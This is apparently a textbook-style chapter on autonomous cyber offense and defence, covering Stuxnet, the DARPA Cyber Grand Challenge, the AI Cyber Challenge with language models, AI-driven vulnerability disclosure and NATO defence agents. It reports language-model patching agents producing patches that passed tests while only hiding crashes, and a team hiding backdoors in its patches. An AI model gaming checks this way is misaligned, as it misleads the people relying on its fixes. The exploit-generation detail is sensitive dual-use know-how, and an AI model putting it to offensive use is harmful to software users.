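A developer can try to limit where a program runs or what it does there. Stuxnet's limits on spread worked badly, and it infected computers in over 155 countries. Its limits on effect mostly worked. Few sites would have had the right controller, at least 33 of the right converters, and motors running fast enough, and nobody has shown that Stuxnet damaged equipment anywhere but Natanz. NotPetya had no comparable check to keep it from doing damage outside Ukraine.

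The effects stay contained only if every check is right. Later versions of Stuxnet still contained a disabled form of the valve attack, which could write to a larger type of controller without checking for the same equipment. If such a controller held a data block with a particular number, Stuxnet would have changed three values in that block. Symantec warns that this could have disrupted an unrelated plant.

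Owners of infected computers had to remove even the inactive copies, and each copy was another chance for someone to discover the operation. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, reported Stuxnet in June 2010. Langner says that the earlier version, which looked almost like an ordinary project file, might never have been discovered without the later one. The attackers lost their secrecy because they contained the spread poorly, even though the copies did little other harm.

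### A fixed plan

Stuxnet was autonomous in that it used data it collected itself to determine when to attack. It also selected one of two variants of the speed attack, depending on which make of converter was more common, and went back to waiting if something went wrong. But people had written all of these rules in advance, and Stuxnet didn't adapt to the results of its attacks. After each attack, it started the next wait without checking whether any centrifuges had broken.

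This made Stuxnet easy to defeat by accident. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in a cascade, which Langner says would have made the valve attack useless. A human attacker with access to the plant could have adjusted the valve settings, but adapting Stuxnet would have required a new version.

Stuxnet could attack without commands only because the attackers had done so much work beforehand. Symantec estimates that the later version took five to ten main developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Langner argues that they must have tested the attacks on a working cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond differently. They also needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, some of which the IAEA didn't have.

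The attackers kept some control over copies outside the plant. The control servers could send new code to any infected computer that was online, and computers on the same local network passed updates to each other. But Langner says the attackers had no way to call off the attack, because nothing in Stuxnet could remove its code from an infected controller. The end date wouldn't have stopped it, since Stuxnet checked the date only when installing itself on a Windows computer. In principle, the attackers could have written an update to clean the controllers, but they would have had to get it into the plant the same way they got Stuxnet in, and it might not have reached every copy.

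### Lindsay's argument and the replies

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2013) concludes that cyber weapons slightly strengthen strong states against weak ones, and that they are harder to build and easier to defend against than people assume. He disagrees with the many commentators who took Stuxnet as proof that they help weak states against strong ones and make attack easier than defence. Lindsay also concludes that they are most attractive when deterrence works, which makes sense if a state turns to secret sabotage because open war would be too damaging.

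Lindsay defended this view in *A Cyber Disagreement* (Lindsay and Kello, 2014), an exchange with Lucas Kello of Oxford University. The US government had reportedly approved $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, on top of what it already spent on its intelligence agencies. Iran's defences cost far less. Iran had kept default passwords and left known flaws unpatched, and after Stuxnet was discovered it got expert analysis and patches from the rest of the world for free. Lindsay also argues that the need for secrecy limited the damage, because destroying the plant's centrifuges all at once would have exposed the attack.

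Kello sees the secrecy as a strength and thinks that defending against such attacks is enormously expensive. He argues more broadly that cyber weapons add new kinds of harm between peace and war, even if they don't win wars. Lindsay accepts that states use them mostly for spying, disruption and protest, but sees this as a sign of weakness, since they are of little use for conquering or coercing another state. He has since changed his emphasis. In a talk announced by the Hertie School in Berlin, he treats Stuxnet as one part of two decades of covert campaigns rather than a single act of war.

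Lindsay's point about cost is convincing for Natanz, but Natanz was an unusually hard target. Langner agrees that the attack required a state's resources but argues that similar attacks on other targets would not. Attackers who accept less precision and more failures could choose power stations or chemical plants, many of which use the same equipment from a few suppliers. Lindsay wrote in 2014 that Stuxnet was the only known cyberattack to have damaged physical infrastructure. Attackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, which supports Langner's view that ordinary infrastructure is easier to attack. But the power was back within hours both times, so these attacks are weak evidence against Lindsay's claim that cyber weapons achieve little by themselves.

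## The 2016 DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge

Unlike Stuxnet, which carried out a plan that people had written for one plant, the machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge had to attack and defend programs that the machines' developers had never seen. A **cyber reasoning system** finds vulnerabilities, proves them with working exploits and patches them, all without human help. Seven such systems competed in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. DARPA wrote in *Cyber Grand Challenge* that it hoped defences acting at machine speed might one day end the attackers' advantage.

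### Rules

The contest was a version of capture the flag, a game in which each team defends its own copies of a set of programs and attacks the other teams' copies. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the final, records 96 rounds in 9 hours and 12 minutes. The teams reported 95 rounds in their papers, perhaps because the rounds were numbered from zero. Either way, a round lasted just under six minutes on average.

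*Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes the final from the perspective of the team whose machine, Mechanical Phish, came third. Over the day the organisers released 82 challenges, each made up of one program or a few that worked together. Up to 30 were in play at a time, and each stayed for at least ten rounds. The machines received only the compiled code, not the source code.

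The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA created for the contest. DECREE had seven system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, while Linux has several hundred. With these calls, a program could send data, receive it, wait for it, obtain memory, release memory, get random numbers and stop. It couldn't store files.

The machines sent their exploits and patches to the organisers instead of attacking one another directly. The organisers began running each exploit in the next round and installed each patch two rounds after receiving it.

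### When a patch costs more than it saves

In every round, a machine received a score for each challenge:

score = availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ran from 0 to 100 and measured how well the machine's copy of the program worked. It was the lower of two marks, one for performance and one for correct behaviour.
- Security was 2, or 1 if any opponent exploited the program in that round.
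- Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six opponents whose copies the machine exploited.

Installing a patch reduced availability to zero for one round. Availability also fell in later rounds if the patch made the program more than 5% slower, increased its memory use by more than 5%, or made its file over 20% larger.

Suppose a program will be in play for 20 more rounds and the machine has no exploit for it. If the machine leaves the program unpatched, it scores 100 × 2 × 1 = 200 points a round, or 4,000 in total, minus 100 for each round in which an opponent exploits the program. If it installs a patch that stops every attack but lowers availability to 80, it scores nothing in the first round and 160 in each of the other 19, or 3,040 in total. This patch raises the machine's score only if opponents would otherwise have succeeded in at least ten of the 20 rounds. With a patch that stops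 every attack and doesn't slow the program at all, the machine scores 3,800, which is an improvement if opponents would otherwise have succeeded in at least three rounds.

The teams couldn't do this calculation properly beforehand, because DARPA had not told them how it would turn a slowdown into a lower score.

### Finding flaws

Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs and watching for crashes. It's fast and works on large programs, but it rarely gets past a check that only a few inputs pass. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with two tiny programs. One accepts any number between 10 and 100, and a fuzzer soon finds one. The other accepts only 12,345, the number whose square is 152,399,025. A fuzzer that picked numbers up to a billion at random would need about a billion attempts on average to find it.

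**Symbolic execution** treats the input as an unknown, *x*, and collects the conditions that *x* must meet for the program to follow a certain path. A constraint solver then looks for a value that meets all of them. For the second program, the conditions are *x* > 10 and *x*² = 152,399,025, and the solver finds 12,345 without guessing. But each yes-or-no decision in a program can double the number of paths, so 30 decisions in a row can produce about a billion.

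Driller, the part of Mechanical Phish that found flaws, combines the two methods:

1. A fuzzer called AFL alters inputs and keeps each one that makes the program move between two pieces of code in a way no earlier input had.
2. The symbolic part follows only the paths of these inputs. Wherever a path passes a branch that the fuzzer hasn't taken, it solves for an input that would take it.
3. The fuzzer receives the new inputs and continues from there.

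The fuzzer therefore does most of the exploring, and the slower method helps it past the difficult checks. On 126 programs from the contest's qualifying round, *Driller* found as many vulnerabilities as the round's top-scoring team in the same time.

Mayhem, the eventual winner, also combined the two methods but grew out of symbolic execution. Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues describe an early version from Carnegie Mellon University in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*. It attached a working exploit to every flaw it reported, so nobody had to check whether the flaw was real. ForAllSecure, a company that came out of this research, then spent two years preparing Mayhem for the contest. A team member calls the symbolic executor the system's core in ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*.

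### From a crash to an exploit

A crash shows that something is wrong with a program, but an attacker needs to control what happens next. The contest accepted two kinds of proof. In the first, the exploit crashed the program while controlling at least 20 bits of both the address the program was about to jump to and one other register (a small storage slot in the processor). Those bits had to match numbers that the organisers' system supplied for that attack, and the chance of matching all 40 by luck is about one in a trillion. In the second, the exploit read four consecutive bytes from a secret area of memory.

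Mechanical Phish had two tools for turning crashes into exploits. The faster one changed the crashing input one byte at a time to learn which bytes ended up in the jump address and the register, then set those bytes to the required values. This suits flaws like the one in fingerd, where part of the input replaced the jump address unchanged. If the program first transformed the bytes, for example by multiplying them, the second tool, Rex, traced the crash symbolically and solved for an input that would produce the required values. A third tool looked for inputs that made the program reveal secret bytes without crashing.

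In the final, Team Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, found exploitable crashes in over 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits. A check left in the code by accident kept the system from attacking challenges with more than one program. The team attributed the rest of the shortfall to scheduling faults it could not identify.

### Patching without finding the flaw

Mechanical Phish added the same set of protections to every program, whether or not it had found a flaw there. A programmer would instead repair the faulty line, as Keith Bostic did with fingerd.

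One of these protected stored jump addresses like the one the Morris worm overwrote in fingerd. The patched program scrambled each address with a random number chosen at startup and unscrambled it just before use. If an attacker overwrote an address without knowing the number, the program would jump to a useless address and crash instead of following the attacker's instructions. Another protection stopped the program from sending out any four consecutive secret bytes.

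Such protections can stop attacks on flaws that nobody has found, but they leave the flaws in place. The team had also planned to patch individual flaws, but gave up for lack of time and people, and because each further patch would have meant another round of downtime.

To make up for the extra work, Mechanical Phish removed unnecessary instructions elsewhere in the program. The patched program was often no slower than the original, because the organisers had compiled most programs without the usual optimisations. A system that patched ordinary commercial software would have much less to remove.

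Opponents could download every patched program, so the team also made its own hard to study. They added code that froze QEMU, an emulator that researchers use to run programs under observation. They also hid a backdoor in each patch, which let Mechanical Phish exploit any opponent that copied the patch. The code that froze QEMU had the side effect of breaking part of the live display for the audience.

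The qualifying round had counted any crash as an exploit, which rewarded much cruder patches. Team Shellphish looked through the published patches and found that at least one successful team had made programs exit wherever they would have crashed. This earned the team points for defence but made the programs no more useful to their users.

### Deciding what to submit

Mechanical Phish had a separate component for choosing which exploits and patches to submit, and when. It used each exploit as soon as it was ready. It patched each program once, in the program's second round, or one round later if it had an exploit to use first. If the organisers' feedback showed that the program's availability had fallen too far, it restored the original version and never patched that program again.

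Team Shellphish chose this policy because they expected opponents to exploit about 70% of the programs. Mayhem was more selective and patched only ten. Brumley (2018), who led its team, says that a system had to recognise when installing a patch would do more harm than good.

Computerworld points out that the machines followed preset policies. They found new flaws and wrote new exploits during the contest, adapting far more than Stuxnet or Mirai did. But people had decided in advance how each machine should weigh attack against defence, and Mechanical Phish couldn't replace its patching policy when the 70% estimate turned out to be wrong.

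### Results

| Machine (team) | Points | Challenges it exploited | Challenges on which opponents exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus (DeepRed) | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy (Disekt) | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

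DARPA (2016) confirmed Mayhem's and Xandra's places the next day but did not verify third place until 7 August. The prizes were $2 million for first place, $1 million for second and $750,000 for third.

Mechanical Phish exploited the most challenges and was exploited on the fewest, so its third place was mostly due to its patching policy. It produced patches for 78 of the 82 challenges and had to withdraw 17, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. In earlier tests, fewer than 2% of its patches had caused these problems. Team Shellphish estimate that downtime after patches lost it about 17,000 points, more than the 15,590 by which it trailed Mayhem. Most of the patches protected against attacks that never came, since opponents exploited Mechanical Phish on only 12 challenges.

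Some of the trouble came from the organisers' measurements. After Mechanical Phish patched one program in round 39, the measured performance of all its patched programs dropped, and it withdrew all the patches. In the first round of a challenge, every machine ran the same unpatched program, yet Mechanical Phish's availability averaged 98.2% and Jima's 99.9%. Adjusting the scores to give every machine the same first-round availability brings Mechanical Phish closer to second place but doesn't change the order.

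Mayhem won even though it stopped working partway through the contest. Nearly all its successful attacks came in the first 49 rounds. *The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016) analysed the contest's raw data and found that Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it was taking too long to receive data. It may have been malfunctioning for a while before then.

An idle machine would still have collected points, because its programs would have kept running with no downtime from patches. Team Shellphish calculated that such a machine would have scored 255,678, slightly more than Mechanical Phish. They assumed that after anyone's first successful attack on a challenge, opponents would exploit the idle machine in every remaining round. The calculation leaves out exploits that teams may have held back because every opponent had already patched. Mayhem finished about 14,000 points above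 the idle score, so its early work helped, but much of every machine's score came from leaving working programs alone.

DARPA then invited Mayhem to play against human teams at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the same city. Mayhem came last of 15, according to Communications of the ACM. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, was neither surprised nor bothered, and called the contest only a first step. In *Mechanical Phish*, Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) describe how they used the system of that name at DEF CON as a tool to help human players.

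### Attack or patch

Whoever finds a flaw can exploit it or patch it, but either choice reveals information to others. An attack delivers the exploit to the victim, who may record it and use it against others. A patch lets others locate the flaw by comparing the new program with the old one, which makes anyone who hasn't installed the patch easier to attack.

Each machine had access to most of the traffic sent to it, including attacks, and could download every patch. Teams probably learned less from the patches than the organizers intended. Shellphish didn't dare run its heavier analysis on opponents' patched programs because they might have contained traps like its own, and it knows of no team that did.

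*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models this problem as a game between two players over a single flaw. In each round, a player either knows the flaw or doesn't, and can't see whether the other player knows it. A player who knows the flaw can attack, patch or stockpile (keep the flaw secret for later), while one who doesn't can only wait. The model treats patching and disclosure as the same thing, so a patch ends the secrecy for both players.

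Five quantities describe player *i*:

- *p*ᵢ is the chance of discovering the flaw in a given round.
- *q*ᵢ is the chance of catching the opponent's exploit and reusing it, which the paper calls a ricochet.
- *δ*ᵢ is the number of rounds needed to build an exploit from a published patch.
- *u*ᵢ is the gain from attacking for one round, which is also the opponent's loss.
- *h*ᵢ is the share of the player's own machines that are still vulnerable after disclosure. (The paper's text calls it the patched share, but its formulas only make sense the other way round.)

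An attack by player 1 is worth *u*₁ before disclosure and *u*₁*h*₂ afterwards. Each player estimates how likely the other is to know the flaw and updates that estimate every round. Bao and colleagues work backwards from the last round to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone.

In the first example, player 1 has much more to lose, with *u*₁ = 1 and *u*₂ = 20. Each player has a 50% chance of discovering the flaw in any round, and player 2 catches 90% of attacks. Suppose player 1 knows the flaw and player 2 doesn't. If player 1 stockpiles, the probability that player 2 knows it by the next round is 0.5. If player 1 attacks, that probability rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The attack earns 1 point but adds 0.45 × 20 = 9 points to player 1's expected loss in the next round alone.

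Stockpiling is dangerous too, because player 2 may soon find the flaw independently. Player 1's best strategy is to patch at once and attack two rounds later. By then all of player 1's machines are safe. Player 2 needs ten rounds to patch, so 80% of its machines are still exposed.

In the second example, both players patch as soon as they find the flaw, and neither attacks. Earlier models concluded that at least one player should always attack, but they allowed each player only one move. The patching speeds printed for this example contain an error, since they soon push player 1's vulnerable share below zero, but the result makes sense if both players need ten rounds to patch. Without ricochets, both attack immediately. If player 2 needs 20 rounds to patch, player 1 attacks, because some of player 2's machines are still exposed after player 1 has finished patching. Peace in this model therefore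 depends on both the threat of ricochets and fast patching.

Bao and colleagues also prove that once one player has disclosed the flaw, the other should attack as soon as it has an exploit, because the attack can't reveal a flaw the discloser already knows. This matters for government disclosure policy. The US National Security Agency has said it discloses 91% of the zero-days it finds, but Bao and colleagues point out that it didn't say whether it used any of them before or after disclosure.

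### Replaying the contest

Bao and colleagues tested the model by recalculating Mechanical Phish's score with different decisions. Team Shellphish did the same with simpler rules.

| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch nearly everything (what happened) | 254,452 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 255,678 | 3 |
| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | 2 |
| Follow Bao and colleagues' model | 268,543 | 2 |
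| Attack first, then patch | 271,506 | 1 |

This is weak evidence for the model, which scored only about 1,500 points more than never patching and did worse than the simple rule of attacking first. But the model's parameters were estimated from the first 15 rounds, while Team Shellphish knew the whole contest when they picked the best rule. Because the contest wasn't zero-sum (one machine's gain wasn't always another's equal loss), Bao and colleagues optimised each round separately, so the replay tested little of how the model accounts for later rounds. They also treated the six opponents as one player. All of these replays assume that the opponents would have acted as they did, although a machine that faced more attacks might have patched more.

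The model's assumptions are strong for conflicts between states. It assumes that both players are rational and know each other's skills, and that neither tries to hide them. It also treats each flaw separately, so a player never has to choose which flaw to work on. Another game, FlipIt, focuses on secrecy and timing. In it, two players covertly take control of the same computer from each other.

### Seven machines on a closed network

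Shellphish thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible in 2016. Even after the contest, its system, Mechanical Phish, could handle Linux programs only if they used very few system calls. Real programs read files, share memory with other programs and depend on settings that vary between machines, and an analysis has to model all of this before it can solve for an input.

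The organisers delivered every exploit, so the machines didn't have to find targets, get past firewalls or spread from one computer to another. Stealth had little value, because the organisers gave each machine recordings of the traffic sent to it. Stuxnet could wait before it attacked, but a machine in the contest lost points in every round it waited.

The organisers also set the pace of the contest. A patch took two rounds to come into effect, and Slammer had infected 90% of its victims in less time than that. Within hours, the machines did work that might have taken experts days or weeks, but the final didn't test how they would perform against an attack that lasted only seconds.

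Nobody depended on the contest's programs, so a bad patch only lost a team points. A company whose defence system broke ten of 78 programs would probably switch it off. The machines also couldn't attack a bystander by mistake or provoke retaliation outside the game. Every team had agreed to be attacked, and the attacks stopped when the organisers ended the last round. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software but dropped the attacks between teams.

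## Finding and repairing software flaws with language models

The machines in the 2016 contest had only compiled code. Later systems could also read source code, using **language models**, which are programs trained on large amounts of text and code. DARPA used the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, to test how much this helped. Since then, language models have found flaws in real software much faster than people have repaired them.

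### What language models add

A fuzzer gets stuck at checks that few inputs pass, and symbolic execution works poorly when a program has too many paths. A language model can often get past a difficult check by reading the code around it. If a program decompresses its input, for example, random changes to the compressed data mostly produce garbage, but a model can write a short script that builds suitable data and then compresses it.

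Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the systems of all seven finalists. The lead authors belong to the winning team, but the organisers and members of two rival teams also worked on the study. Six finalists used models to write input scripts, five to look for suspicious code, and all seven to write patches. Some also used a model to judge whether another tool's alert described a real flaw.

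As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in copies of open-source programs. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The finalists together found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzer missed. In 15 of those cases, the organisers had shown them which lines of code had recently changed, so a model could go straight to the new code. Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of this gain, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by rerunning a finalist's system without its language model.

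The models did worse when an input had to pass through a long chain of exact calculations. No system found a flaw that required encrypting the input and then encoding the result.

### How Atlantis worked

 Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH, won the contest with a system called Atlantis. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, describe how it handled each program:

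1. Atlantis compiled the program and set a budget for computing and language models. The budget depended partly on how many harnesses the program had. A harness is a small piece of code that feeds inputs to one part of a program.
2. Several fuzzers ran side by side and shared useful inputs. Language models wrote more inputs, and symbolic execution solved some of the checks.
3. When an input crashed the program, Atlantis ran it again in a copy of the organisers' environment. If the task concerned a recent change, it also checked that the older version didn't crash. It then discarded crashes that looked like ones it already had.
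4. Atlantis passed each remaining crash to its patching agents, language models that could search the code, run tools and react to the results. There were eight designs, and Atlantis stopped when one of them produced a valid patch. The patched program had to compile, survive the crashing input and pass its own tests.
5. Atlantis submitted the crash and the patch together, along with any alert that matched them.

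According to its incomplete logs, Atlantis produced 1,003 crashing inputs, of which 118 passed the organisers' check, and 47 patches, of which 41 passed.

### The final

The scored round of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge lasted about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025) reports the results.

| | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
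| Planted flaws, out of 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Real flaws, DARPA's count | 18 | 11 |
| Real flaws, Zhang and colleagues' count | 25 | 12 |

DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so success rates in older accounts are lower. DARPA later corrected its announcement, but one passage still gives 68% as the share of found flaws that the teams patched. The teams patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found. The two counts of real flaws may differ because people kept checking the reports after the announcement.

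The organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from all the teams, ran the program's tests and then had people examine the patch. The human check was essential. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler patching agents, one of them the commercial tool Claude Code. Of the 110 patches that passed every automatic test, 46 were wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, for example by limiting how often a faulty loop could run. One made an image program draw the wrong colours along edges. For the top two teams, 16% and 21% of submitted patches were wrong.

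DARPA reports that submitting a patch took 45 minutes on average and that each task cost about $152. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a "task" is any successful crashing input, patch, judgement of an alert, or bundle of these. Total spending was $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes for only 63 planted flaws. Many must have been duplicates, and one team's system submitted over 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw. Atlantis spent $103,300 and found 43 planted flaws, or about $2,400 per flaw, including patching. Neither the per-task nor the per-flaw cost includes the two years of development.

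The ranking depended heavily on reliability. The systems in second and third place stopped scoring partway through, possibly because one program needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

Unlike in 2016, the systems never attacked one another. A crash was enough to prove a flaw, so the systems did not have to write an exploit that took control of the program. Submitting a patch caused no downtime and gave opponents nothing to study. A finding lost up to half its points as the deadline approached, which rewarded speed, but no attacker was trying to use the flaw first.

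### From candidates to accepted patches

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws. The company also used this and other models to search open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
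| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but Anthropic had hired the firms, and they had reviewed only a sixth of the total. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review, so some of those may be false. Patches are the best evidence that a finding was real and worth fixing, though they take time to appear. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down its reports.

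The backlog has grown even though maintainers are fixing more flaws. In June, the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cited 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, or about 16 reports per patch. By November the ratio had fallen to 8 to 1, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled to about 4,460.

Reports from the public are less reliable. The OpenSSL project, which maintains widely used encryption software, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that it received a little over 400 reports in 12 months. Only 43 led to a published vulnerability, but someone had to investigate the others too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, the project behind the download tool curl stopped paying for reports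 in January 2026 because so many were poor. Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, complained in May that researchers using the same tools kept reporting the same flaws to its developers.

Organisations with paid staff can keep up better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview in a single version of its Firefox browser.

### The race after disclosure

By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to install the patch. But attackers can study the patch during those 45 days. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic says that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. In TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*, an IBM executive gives a time of as little as 29 minutes. Anthropic's examples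 are individual results and the IBM figure is a fastest case, so they don't show how long a typical exploit takes.

Defenders usually need weeks or months to install a fix. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports that companies commonly test a patch for two to six weeks. The security company Tuskira, which sells products for managing the delay, estimates that it takes three to five months to get from the private report of a flaw to an installed fix. It reached this figure by adding up the time for each step.

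Code Red's patching rate of about 1.5 percentage points a day is an old but direct measurement of how quickly patches are installed. At that pace, the average machine would wait 33 days for installation. If an exploit is ready before testing of the patch ends, the average machine is exposed to it for the testing time plus the wait for installation, minus the time needed to write the exploit.

| Exploit ready after | Testing | Average wait for installation | Average exposure |
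|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 14 days | 33 days | 42 days |
| 3 hours | 14 days | 33 days | 47 days |
| 3 hours | 2 days | 5 days | 7 days |

Speeding up the attacker from five days to three hours adds only about five days of exposure, a small increase because the defender was already so slow to install the patch. This calculation excludes the time needed to find the flaw and write the patch. Finding a flaw sooner helps if an attacker would otherwise have found it independently. But once the patch is public, having written it in 45 minutes rather than two weeks doesn't make the defender any safer.

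Shorter testing has its own risks. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several US agencies within about a week. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Senator Mark Warner blamed organisations' haste to install security fixes. The evidence for his claim is thin. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix but did not say what the fix was for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

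An organisation can also switch off a vulnerable service while it tests the patch. According to *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* in International Business Times UK, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended this in October 2026 for websites that couldn't immediately fix serious flaws in the programming language PHP.

### Does automation favour attack or defence?

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that whether attackers or defenders benefit depends on how much both sides invest. According to the summary in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), they argued that extra investment tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high.

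A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any flaw with probability *p*, independently. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers are left with 100*p*(1 − *p*) usable flaws on average. As *p* increases, this number rises until each side finds half of the flaws, then falls. If defenders fix only a share *s* of what they find, the number is 100*p*(1 − *sp*).

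| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

If defenders fix less than half of the flaws they find, the turning point never comes, and better tools on both sides always leave attackers with more usable flaws. The 12% is the patched share of Anthropic's reports in November. It will probably rise as maintainers work through the backlog, but it counts published patches, which many users won't have installed.

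Language models may favour defence because developers can search their code before they release it, and one repair can protect every user. Developers may also get better tools first, as Anthropic's partners did. The duplicate reports to Linux suggest that different people using the same tools find many of the same flaws. If attackers do too, early repairs would leave them with fewer flaws than the table predicts. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a November report that Torvalds saw signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches had peaked. This could mean that the tools are running out of flaws to find in Linux, but Linux has far more developers than most projects.

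Language models may favour attackers, because one unrepaired flaw can be enough for an attack and attackers don't have to test their work for side effects on other people's systems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result applies only to organisations that invest in defence. Many don't, and better tools for finding flaws won't protect a company that never installs the patches.

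*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that an overall verdict on whether AI favors attackers or defenders is useful, partly because people use "balance" to mean different things, such as the incentive to attack, the damage done or the cost to each side. Automation could make attacks cheaper and more frequent while well-maintained systems suffer less damage from them. The balance can also differ between two users of the same program if one installs patches within days and the other takes months.

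## Autonomous cyber defence agents

A patch closes a flaw but doesn't remove an attacker who has already got in. An **autonomous cyber defence agent** is software that observes a network, chooses defensive actions and carries them out without human approval. Military researchers began designing such agents for places where no human defender could help in time.

### Defending a vehicle that nobody can reach

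In 2016 NATO set up a research group on the problem, IST-152. The group's *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron et al., 2018) begins with a single vehicle, ship or drone that has several computers, at least one of which is probably infected with malware. Normally the vehicle would send data to a central team of analysts, but the enemy may be jamming its radio, or it may have to keep radio silence to stay hidden. The crew, if there is one, has neither the skills nor the time to fight malware.

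Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, add that future battlefield networks will be too complex for people to monitor, and that enemies will use malware that finds its own targets and plans its own attacks. They call the agents that would fight it "goodware". The prediction about malware was speculative in 2019, since even Stuxnet had followed a fixed plan. Even if the prediction is wrong, simple malware on a vehicle that has lost contact is dangerous enough to justify the agents.

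Goodware resembles counter-worms such as Welchia, but Kott and colleagues say their agent would copy itself only between friendly computers, and only in exceptional circumstances. Staying on friendly computers answers the objection that counter-worms enter computers without the owner's consent, but a faulty agent could still damage the computers it protects. Kott and colleagues accept that risk because, in combat, doing nothing may lead to deaths.

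### How the agent works

Kott and colleagues illustrate their design with a parked vehicle. Mechanics connect a maintenance computer that carries malware, which moves into the system that controls the vehicle. Each of the vehicle's main systems has its own agent, with five functions:

1. **Sensing and estimating the state of the network.** The agent collects data about the vehicle's systems and about itself, and compares them with known patterns. In the example, it detects the malware scanning the vehicle's other systems for a way in.
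2. **Planning and choosing.** The agent looks through its possible responses, ranks them by cost, speed and risk, and checks them against its goals.
3. **Acting.** It carries out the plan, checks whether each action worked, and adjusts the plan if necessary.
4. **Cooperating.** It warns the other agents. The malware breaks into the system that handles orders and status reports, then tries the radio. The radio's agent has already had a warning and refuses any change to the radio's settings, so the attack fails.
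5. **Learning.** The agent uses the results to improve its later decisions.

The agents then isolate their systems, and the maintenance team finds the malware. The example favours the defence because the vehicle is parked, its radio works, a command post is checking on it and people do the final clean-up. The example therefore leaves out the conditions that were supposed to make the agent necessary.

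The design also lacks detail. Kott and colleagues leave open how an agent would revise a plan while carrying it out, how agents would negotiate and how an agent would monitor its own security. In 2019, Théron and Kott expected such agents to take at least 10 to 15 years to reach daily military use.

### Training by reinforcement learning

Most researchers now train defence agents by **reinforcement learning**. The agent tries actions in a simulated network, receives a reward after each step, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more total reward. The most widely used simulator is CybORG, from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. TTCP, a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries, has used it since 2021 for public contests called the CAGE challenges.

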